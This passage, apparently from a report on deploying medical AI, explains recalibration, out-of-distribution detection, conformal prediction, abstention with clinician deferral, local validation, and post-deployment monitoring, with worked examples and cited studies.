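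If the model ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities, recalibration may be enough. It fits two numbers, a and b, to a small labelled sample from the hospital:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

With a = 0 and b = 0.44, recalibration lowers a predicted risk of 90% to 72%. Recalibration cannot correct a model that ranks patients poorly. To improve the ranking, the hospital may need to retrain part of the model on local cases, which requires more labels and risks overfitting. Zhu and colleagues cite research on sepsis models in which the best way to adapt a model depended on the data available at the new site. Any of these methods changes a model in use, so the hospital has to manage the change as an update.

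### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Comparing a new training method with ordinary training is fair only if both get the same data, network and amount of tuning. Hua and Zhou kept these the same when they compared ten training methods on their simulated hospitals. The table shows the AUCs for four of the methods.

| Method | Average | Worst unseen group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with mild colour augmentation | 0.894 | 0.869 |
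| Domain-adversarial training | 0.887 | 0.835 |
| Worst-group training | 0.880 | 0.783 |
| Their new method, SICA | 0.906 | 0.892 |

Ordinary training beat all eight established alternatives on average. Worst-group training did particularly badly on the palest stain, perhaps because it protects only the groups present in training. But each simulated hospital had the same mix of diagnoses, so there was no link between hospital and disease for these methods to remove. They might do better where such a link exists.

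SICA trains the model to respond the same way to two recoloured versions of an image, among other changes. Its lead of 0.012 over ordinary training was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On images from 150 patients at other institutions, the AUC fell to 0.580 with ordinary training and to 0.502 with SICA, which is about the same as guessing. Hua and Zhou think the main cause was a difference in magnification, which the simulation had not included.

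Evidence from intensive care is a little more encouraging. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that their method, DISCERN, predicted deaths across two databases better than matched ordinary training did, by 0.036 in one direction and 0.035 in the other. They call these experiments exploratory, and other groups still need to repeat them.

The gains that Henriksen and colleagues found are the most convincing because they held across eight encoders and two tasks on large external datasets. Their method also had an advantage over the loss functions in the oral-cancer comparison, because it used real images matched to show the same tissue on different scanners. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from rescanning a few hundred slides than from trying another loss function on the existing data.

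### Matching the remedy to the weakness

The table gives starting points for repairs. Any repair can create a new weakness, so the tester should repeat the original tests afterwards, including those for calibration and the worst-served group.

| Weakness found in testing | Remedy to try first | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital predicts diagnosis in the training data | Add or reweight cases, or use worst-group training | Some patients in every combination of hospital and diagnosis | Overfitting the rare combinations |
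| Accuracy falls when only the stain changes | Colour augmentation | No new data | Ignoring colour that matters medically |
| The same slide gets different answers on different scanners | Consistency penalties on the model above the encoder | Slides scanned on several machines | Lower accuracy if the penalty is too strong |
| Several tools share an encoder with a strong centre signature | Another encoder, or fine-tuning on matched tissue | Matched images and a retest of every tool | Worse calibration or lost biology |
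| Hospitals differ by a shift and scale, and nobody can change the encoder | ComBat, if the hospitals have a similar mix of diagnoses | At least 20 to 30 patients per hospital | Erasing disease differences |
| Ranking is good at a new hospital but the probabilities are wrong | Recalibration | A small labelled local sample | Too few cases for a reliable correction |
| The encoder discards the finding, such as a small lesion | A different or retrained encoder | Test cases that show the finding | Wasting effort on later corrections, which cannot restore it |

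## Letting the model say when it should not be trusted

Developers cannot fix every weakness in a model or foresee every change in a hospital. A model can still be useful if it refers the cases it is likely to get wrong to a clinician. To find those cases, developers use calibrated probabilities and detectors for unfamiliar inputs. They then set a rule for when the model abstains, or withholds its answer.

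### Measuring and correcting calibration

The expected calibration error, used earlier to test the blood-cell classifiers, can be low even when one group of predictions has a large error. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Average predicted risk | Patients | Had the disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 (10%) | 0 points |
| 50% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 20 points |

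The average error, weighted by each group's share of the patients, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 points. But the error is 20 points for the patients a doctor is most likely to treat, so a report should give each group's error as well as the average.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by one constant. A constant of 2.6 would lower the 90% prediction to the correct 70%, but it would leave the 50% prediction unchanged and raise the 10% prediction, which was already correct, to 30%. The two-number recalibration described earlier can also shift all the log-odds up or down. With a = −0.68 and b = 0.69, it would change the 90%, 50% and 10% predictions to about 70%, 34% and 10%.

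Both methods learn their correction from one set of patients, so it may not suit others. A change in prevalence is enough to make it wrong, as in the tuberculosis example. Unfamiliar images can cause worse errors, because a linear probe's log-odds, w · z + b, keep growing as a representation moves away from the boundary between two classes. An image unlike any in the training data can therefore get a probability close to 100%.

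Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on videos of this kind, but 94% on videos of robotic instruments in pig kidney operations. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores also stayed high for some of the destroyed binding pockets described earlier.

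### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ too much from the development data for the model to be trusted. A common score measures how far an input's representation, z, lies from the average representation in the development data, μ. It counts the distance in each entry, k, in units of that entry's usual spread, s:

D = √( Σ ((z_k − μ_k) / s_k)² )

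This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and the full version also allows for correlations between entries. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest development images or use the model's confidence. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, train a small network to compress and rebuild the representations of familiar images, then flag images whose representations the network rebuilds badly. They report better results than established detectors on three types of medical image.

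Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The table gives the AUCs for four of them. The first three columns come from a classifier of dividing cells, and the last from a classifier of brain MRI scans.

| Detector | Cells: new scanner | Cells: other tumours or species | Cells: other specimens and stains | Brain MRI: new scanner or scan type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, late layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
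| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Highest class probability | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two distance detectors that used a late layer separated brain scans from heart and abdominal scans perfectly, but could barely detect a change of microscope scanner. Their good results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because that test changed the type of MRI scan as well as the scanner.

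Detectors miss a new scanner even though simple probes can easily identify the hospital, because a probe is trained on labelled images from both hospitals and can find the direction in the representation that separates them. A detector has only the home hospital's data. Suppose a representation has 1,000 independent entries and a new scanner shifts one of them by four standard deviations. A probe trained on both scanners could identify the right one for 98% of images. But D² for familiar images averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift raises that average by only 16, so the detector's AUC would be about 0.60. A heart scan is easier to detect because it changes many entries at once.

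If this detector flagged 5% of familiar images, it would flag about 10% of those from the new scanner. That is too few to protect individual patients, but drift alarms can detect such a difference across many patients.

The detector in the last row also uses the network's early layers, which respond to colours and edges. It flagged images from the new scanner but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution. A detector that recognises a change of scanner can therefore still miss a new disease. The method also involves tuning the detector on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have.

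Detectors of unusual inputs need to be tested on whether they flag the model's actual errors, as well as on whether they recognise a new dataset, because a model can handle some unusual inputs correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. Surgical smoke makes an image unusual, but may not matter to a model that only has to recognise an instrument in a clear part of the picture. If a detector flagged every slide from a new scanner, the hospital would lose a tool that might work well on those slides. A model can also miss a tiny tumour in a slide that looks like thousands of others from the home hospital.

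### Choosing how many cases to hand over

A hospital can use these tools in sequence. It first uses the detector to send unfamiliar inputs to a clinician, then uses the calibrated probability to decide which of the model's remaining answers to accept. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having a clinician review the case, and the clinician would get the case right, the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. This rule works only if the model is well calibrated.

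A tester chooses the threshold by ranking the cases by confidence, removing the least certain ones step by step, and plotting the error among the rest. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail* does this on external data for a model that outlines liver tumours. The Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 1.

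| Cases handed over | Average Dice score on the rest | Complete failures among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.366 | 28.8% |
| 30% | 0.516 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.627 | 0% |

The improvement up to about 20% came entirely from removing 22 cases in which the model had found no tumour. Those cases can be spotted without a confidence score, so the score became useful only beyond that point. Most of the cases in the first 30% had small tumours, so the model was reliable mainly for patients whose tumours were easy to see.

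Some curves are much less favourable. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that accuracy on shifted images of the digestive tract rose from 68% to 85%, but only after the model had handed over three-quarters of the cases. Among the cases it kept, it still missed 39% of the abnormal ones.

A threshold for abstaining that was chosen at one site may not work at another. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a model kept 32% of cases from its original source, abstained on the rest, and was wrong on 2% of those it kept. On images from other devices, it kept 12% and was wrong on 7% of those, so abstaining more often did not fully compensate for the shift.

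### Conformal prediction with 99 patients

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard version. With 99 labelled patients whom the developer did not use for training, and a 10% error target, it works like this:

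1. For each patient, calculate an error score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

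The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. In symbols, for an error target α,

P(correct diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

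The condition is that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them all would not change their joint probabilities. The model does not have to be good, but a poor one produces large, unhelpful sets.

The 90% is an average over new patients and over possible calibration sets. A single calibration set of 99 patients could easily give a long-run coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct diagnosis) from about 83% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually give coverage between 88% and 92%.

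The coverage guarantee applies to all the prediction sets together, so it does not ensure that a model can safely accept the sets with one diagnosis and hand over the rest. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give an extreme example with two possible diagnoses. If 90% of the sets contain both and the other 10% contain only the wrong one, coverage is exactly 90%, yet every set with one diagnosis is wrong. They recommend methods that directly control accuracy on the cases a model keeps.

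### Patients and hospitals that the guarantee misses

Average coverage of 90% can hide a group that the method fails completely. If 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, prediction sets that always cover A and never cover B still meet the target. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a skin-lesion dataset, where coverage was above target for harmless moles and below it for melanomas. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that several clinically important groups in hospital records missed the coverage target even though overall coverage met it.

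Even average coverage can fall below its target at a new hospital. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) used one collection of photographs to calibrate models that grade diabetic eye disease. On an outside collection, a standard method with a 90% target covered the correct grade for only 63% of images. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports even lower coverage in kidney disease, 22% to 25% on another dataset. One model gave each patient in that dataset a single answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

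### What weighting and recalibration can restore

If the guarantee fails for a particular group, the developer can calculate a separate threshold for that group. This restores the guarantee within the group as long as its new patients resemble its calibration patients. However, a rare group may have too few cases for calibration.

Conformal prediction also does not guarantee the target coverage at each hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions of death for 106,488 intensive-care patients in 82 hospitals. It tested separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement in their records. For one model, this reduced the worse-off group's average distance from the target coverage from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. When each hospital was evaluated separately, the gains were smaller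 for all three models, and one model did worse than with a single threshold. Pooled results can hide this because coverage of 80% at one hospital and 100% at another can average 90%.

Weighting can help if the mix of patients has changed but similar patients still have the same risks. Each calibration patient gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x at the new hospital / probability of x in the calibration data

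Suppose younger patients make up 20% of the calibration data and 60% of the new hospital's patients. Each younger patient's score then gets a weight of 3, and each older patient's score gets a weight of 0.5. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to calculate the threshold from these weighted scores. If only prevalence has changed, Mehrtens and colleagues suggest reweighting by diagnosis instead.

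Weighting cannot help when a new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration data, because there are no similar cases to give more weight. It also fails if the relationship between inputs and diagnoses has changed. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, weighted and unweighted versions of one method both reached 85% coverage, below the 95% target.

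Recalibrating on labelled local cases is more dependable. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the target coverage at new pathology centres with 1,000 local images. But a prediction set that reaches the target coverage may still list too many diagnoses to be useful. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* reports that recalibrating one model on 10% of a new site's labelled data raised coverage from 75% to 95%, but reduced the share of cases given a single diagnosis from 95% to 21%.

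### Flagging sentences in medical summaries

A summary can contain dozens of claims, so withholding all of it because of one doubtful sentence wastes a lot of good text. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead applies conformal methods to individual sentences. It flags summary statements that the source may not support (hallucinations) and important source sentences that the summary may have left out (omissions).

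For hallucinations, a language model scores how well the source supports each sentence, and CARE flags those below a threshold. With n calibration documents, the threshold must satisfy

(documents with a missed hallucination + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For 350 documents and α = 15%, up to 51 may contain a hallucination that CARE did not flag. The omission rule adjusts two thresholds together, one for how important a point is and one for whether the summary covers it. It is designed to keep the average share of missed omissions per document below 15%, with 95% confidence. Both guarantees hold on average across similar documents, so neither ensures that a particular patient's summary is safe.

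| Source documents | Summaries with a missed hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions missed | Source sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 14% | 5.7% | 29% |
| Hospital records, public dataset | 12.5% | 14% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Radiology findings | 5.7% | 24% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Hospital records, private dataset | 12.8% | 23% | 9.1% | 66% |
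| Research articles | 6.8% | 8% | 7.4% | 72% |

CARE met its targets, but on long records a clinician would have to review most of the source again, an average of 236 sentences per patient in the private dataset. Meeting the same hallucination target by withholding whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them.

Bedi and colleagues also tested CARE under shift, where its guarantees no longer apply, by moving the omission thresholds between the five datasets without recalibrating. Of the 20 transfers, 19 stayed within the 15% limit, and the other, from private to public hospital records, reached 15.5%. This is encouraging, but the thresholds had a margin because they were cautious to begin with. Hallucination thresholds set on short private records let errors through in 17.5% of the long ones, probably because longer summaries contain more sentences that can be wrong.

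The guarantees also depend on what counts as an error. GPT-5 labelled the calibration data. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of the conversations, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions that one identified and 21.0% of those that the other identified.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then completed 75 reviews with or without CARE. The share of omissions that either they or CARE identified rose from 50.4% without CARE to 79.0% with it, and reviews took no longer. However, this measure counts every omission that CARE highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE, so CARE has not yet been shown to improve the final text.

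### The clinicians who receive the deferred cases

The case for abstention looks strong in breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past examinations, half used to set the thresholds and half to test them. The model alone classified the 38% of examinations on which it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled almost the same number of women.

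Radiologists may save less than 38% of their time, because the mammograms left for them are probably harder to read. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to need a radiologist's reading. The thresholds and the test data also came from the same screening programme, so the study does not show what would happen elsewhere.

Studies like this one assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read descriptions of hospital patients struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the model's predictions or, in place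 of the wrong ones, a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the predictions that the system would withhold, about 11% of which were actually correct.

| Situation | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, despite instructions to the contrary. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, so training might help, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

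The study used written cases in an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do. A real system would show some wrong predictions, and clinicians might trust those more because the system appeared to filter out errors.

Abstention may prevent few errors if it leads clinicians to check the model's remaining answers less carefully. Suppose a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 80% of them, so 12 get through. Now suppose the model abstains on 300 cases and makes 14 errors on the other 700. If clinicians still catch 80%, about 3 get through. If they come to trust the model and catch only 20%, about 11 get through, nearly as many as before. Clinicians will also make some mistakes on the 300 cases handed to them. A hospital can check for this overreliance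 by having clinicians read a random sample of the cases the model answered, without seeing its answers, and comparing their conclusions with the decisions made in routine use.

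## Introducing a model in a hospital and monitoring it

A model can pass every test described so far and still do badly in a particular hospital, because those tests used other hospitals' scanners, records and staff. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with a widely used electronic record system and predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network. More than half of US hospitals adopted it, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). An outside evaluation then found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Any of these hospitals could have checked for this problem by running the model on its own past patients before turning on the alerts.

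### From past records to live use

A cautious hospital introduces a model in stages and moves on only if the results meet limits it set beforehand.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Runs the model on recent past cases | Whether accuracy and calibration hold for its own patients |
| Silent trial | Runs the model on live data but hides the outputs from staff | Whether the model still works with data as they arrive |
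| Limited supervised use | Shows the outputs to a few trained staff, who check each one | How people respond and how much work the tool creates |
| Controlled trial | Randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the tool | Whether patients do better |
| Routine monitoring | Tracks inputs, outputs and later diagnoses | Whether performance is changing |

Local validation should use consecutive cases from the past few months, because a hand-picked sample tends to contain clearer images and more obvious disease. If the disease is rare, the hospital can add older confirmed cases to measure sensitivity, but it should still measure false alarms on the consecutive cases.

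A silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but staff don't see its outputs, can reveal problems that a test on past records misses. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the laboratory releases the result at 10:00. If the archive stores only the time of the draw, a test on past records will give the model the result an hour before it was available. In a silent trial, the model has only the data that have arrived. The hospital can also adjust the model during the trial, but it then needs new cases to test the adjusted version. Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide what to do if a hidden output suggests that staff have missed an emergency.

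Neither of these stages shows how clinicians will react. In the survey experiment with 259 clinicians, withholding a prediction changed their treatment decisions. Supervised use is therefore the first test of the whole workflow, and the first stage at which the tool can harm someone. A tool that affects serious treatment decisions should then go through a controlled trial. For alerts, randomising wards is often better than randomising patients, because staff who learn from the alerts may also change how they treat patients in the control group.

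### Should local validation replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and keep repeating the test. They object that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, then treat a good score on one or two of them as proof that a model works everywhere. Models that use information about how a hospital delivers care should not be expected to transfer. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, that result would need explaining. Epic moved in this direction after its sepsis model was criticized, announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

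Much of this is generally agreed. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, had already noted that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, so one good external result cannot establish that a model will perform well elsewhere or later. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* criticises journals that insist on external validation for every new model, because this encourages researchers to use small or unrepresentative datasets.

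Researchers disagree about whether external validation is still necessary. *From bedside to bench* considers it essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. It also warns of difficulties in validating a tool already in use. One is that a useful model changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80 early and prevent half of them from deteriorating. The records now show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%. Retraining the model on these records could also teach it that the 40 patients who were treated successfully were not at risk.

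Local samples can also be too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. A large external study could provide a precise estimate for every hospital with similar patients.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the most sensible position, which is to match the validation to the planned use. A hospital that builds a model only for itself can rely mainly on local tests. A product sold to many hospitals also needs external validation, because buyers have to decide which models are worth testing locally. Local tests should therefore not replace external validation for these products, but Youssef and colleagues are right that a hospital cannot learn from external results whether a model works there today.

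### Hospitals that cannot do the testing

In 2024, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said he did not know of a single US health system capable of the validation that AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Many hospitals do some validation, however. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those serving poorer areas ran these checks less often. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* lists what such hospitals may lack, including staff with the right skills, money to adapt the tools and suitable computer systems. People interviewed for Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* also doubted that every site could sustain the work or spare the clinicians for it.

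*RAISE* (2023) suggests that medical societies, research institutions and companies that run marketplaces for AI tools could do part of the testing, and recommends combining the results of small studies. However, *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) names patient privacy, intellectual property and the models' differing technical requirements as obstacles to shared testing.

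Pooled results can also hide a problem at a single hospital. A small hospital could use a similar hospital's results to decide whether to start a silent trial, but *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) argues that a formal assessment still needs data from the target population.

### The gap in the evidence

Regulators can authorise a tool without establishing that it helps patients. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to run a prospective clinical trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues traced the published evidence for every AI device that the FDA authorised up to 5 December 2025.

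| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| Link to a prospectively registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit.

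The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries of each device and could easily have missed trials that began after authorisation. However, four of the 34 registered studies were retrospective. The study also did not compare these devices with ordinary medical devices, which may have similar gaps. But a separate count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* supports the general picture. It found reports of only six randomised trials for the 691 devices cleared up to 2023 that it examined.

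A reasonable reply is that most of these devices help with diagnosis and may not need outcome trials. If software finds the same kinds of fracture that radiologists already treat successfully, then evidence that it finds more of them is probably enough. A trial large enough to detect an effect on disability would be expensive and might finish after the software was obsolete. The reply is weaker when a model changes how clinicians work or finds milder disease than doctors have treated before, both of which apply to breast screening. Patients with milder disease may not benefit from treatment, so finding more of them may not improve outcomes.

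### What a large trial can show

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

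| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round. They were the trial's main outcome because they tend to be more aggressive. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 1.20 times as high, and the whole confidence interval is below that limit, so AI-supported screening met their criterion. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction that Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026)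 highlights could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group next time if AI simply found them earlier.

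Even so, MASAI is far stronger evidence than a test on past images, because it measured what happened when radiologists used the tool. Their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, running version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. Version 2.1 may well be an improvement, but a screening programme that installs it is no longer using the system tested in the trial.

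### What recalls can reveal

Problems that appear after authorisation sometimes lead to a recall, in which the manufacturer corrects or removes a device. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices, 6% of which had been recalled. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which supports close supervision at the start.

The number of product recalls is a poor measure of how often models fail. A recall may concern a display fault unrelated to the model's accuracy, and a slow decline in sensitivity may not lead to a recall because nobody has noticed it. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that such a decline can go undetected for months, so hospitals need to look for it themselves.

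### What a hospital can check straight away

Some signals are available on the day the model runs, while others depend on a diagnosis that may come much later.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: scanner settings, missing values, patients' ages, unusual representations | At once | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Outputs: the share of patients flagged, average risk, refusals | At once | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
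| Overrides: how often clinicians reject the output | Within hours or days | Errors that clinicians also miss |
| Sensitivity, specificity and calibration | After confirmed diagnoses | Recent changes |

Input checks can detect a change quickly. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 5% of familiar images and about 10% of images from a new scanner. About 150 images are enough to detect a rise of that size with 80% probability, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A department that images 50 patients a day would collect that many in three days.

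Output checks can miss a serious fault. Monitoring the flag rate, for example, is much better at catching extra false alarms than extra missed cases. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 2%, the tuberculosis model described earlier flags 116 people in every 1,000 when its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it flags 114, a difference that would be lost in ordinary daily variation. If its specificity falls to 80% instead, it flags 214, and the staff will notice within days.

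The rate at which clinicians override a model is an ambiguous sign of how well it is working. The rate may rise because the model is getting worse or only because new staff distrust it, and it may fall because the model has improved or because clinicians have stopped checking its output.

### Why a fall in sensitivity takes so long to find

To detect missed cases, the hospital has to wait for confirmed diagnoses. Suppose sensitivity was 90% at first and the hospital wants to know if it drops to 80%. It chooses a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of patients with the disease is

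n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs 69 / 0.02, or about 3,450 patients.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 |
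| 70% | 20 | 1,000 |

A department with 50 patients a day would need 69 days to see 3,450 patients, and one with 10 a day would need almost a year. By then, the model would have missed about seven more cases than at its original sensitivity. The wait for each diagnosis adds to this time, and for interval breast cancers it can be two years.

The hospital could raise an alarm if the model missed 12 or more of the 69 cases. This rule only roughly matches the design because the number of missed cases must be a whole number. It gives a false alarm about 4% of the time and detects the fall about 75% of the time. If the hospital repeated the test on 12 separate batches, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 39%. With control charts, which factories have long used to track faults, the hospital can add up the evidence case by case and set the overall rate of false alarms.

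The calculation also assumes that the hospital learns about the cases the model missed. If only flagged patients have further tests, the model will have found every confirmed case, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The hospital could test a random sample of unflagged patients, but in the tuberculosis example only about one in 440 of them has the disease. Linking the records to a disease registry is often more practical, though slower.

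A large drop in performance can justify action long before the test is complete. For example, if the model misses four of the next five cancers, the hospital should act without waiting for the other 64.

### The same model on different hardware

Besides patients and scanners, the computing set-up can change, and this can alter a model's outputs. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model the same questions in a standard configuration and in one where software divided the work between two graphics processors. The model's parameters and settings were identical in both, but its outputs differed for 25.5% of 48,622 questions from one collection and 45.8% of 16,407 from another.

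Dividing a model's calculation between processors can change its output, because it changes the order of billions of additions and the computer rounds the results. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. Such differences matter when two possible answers are almost tied, and in generated text, one changed word can alter everything after it.

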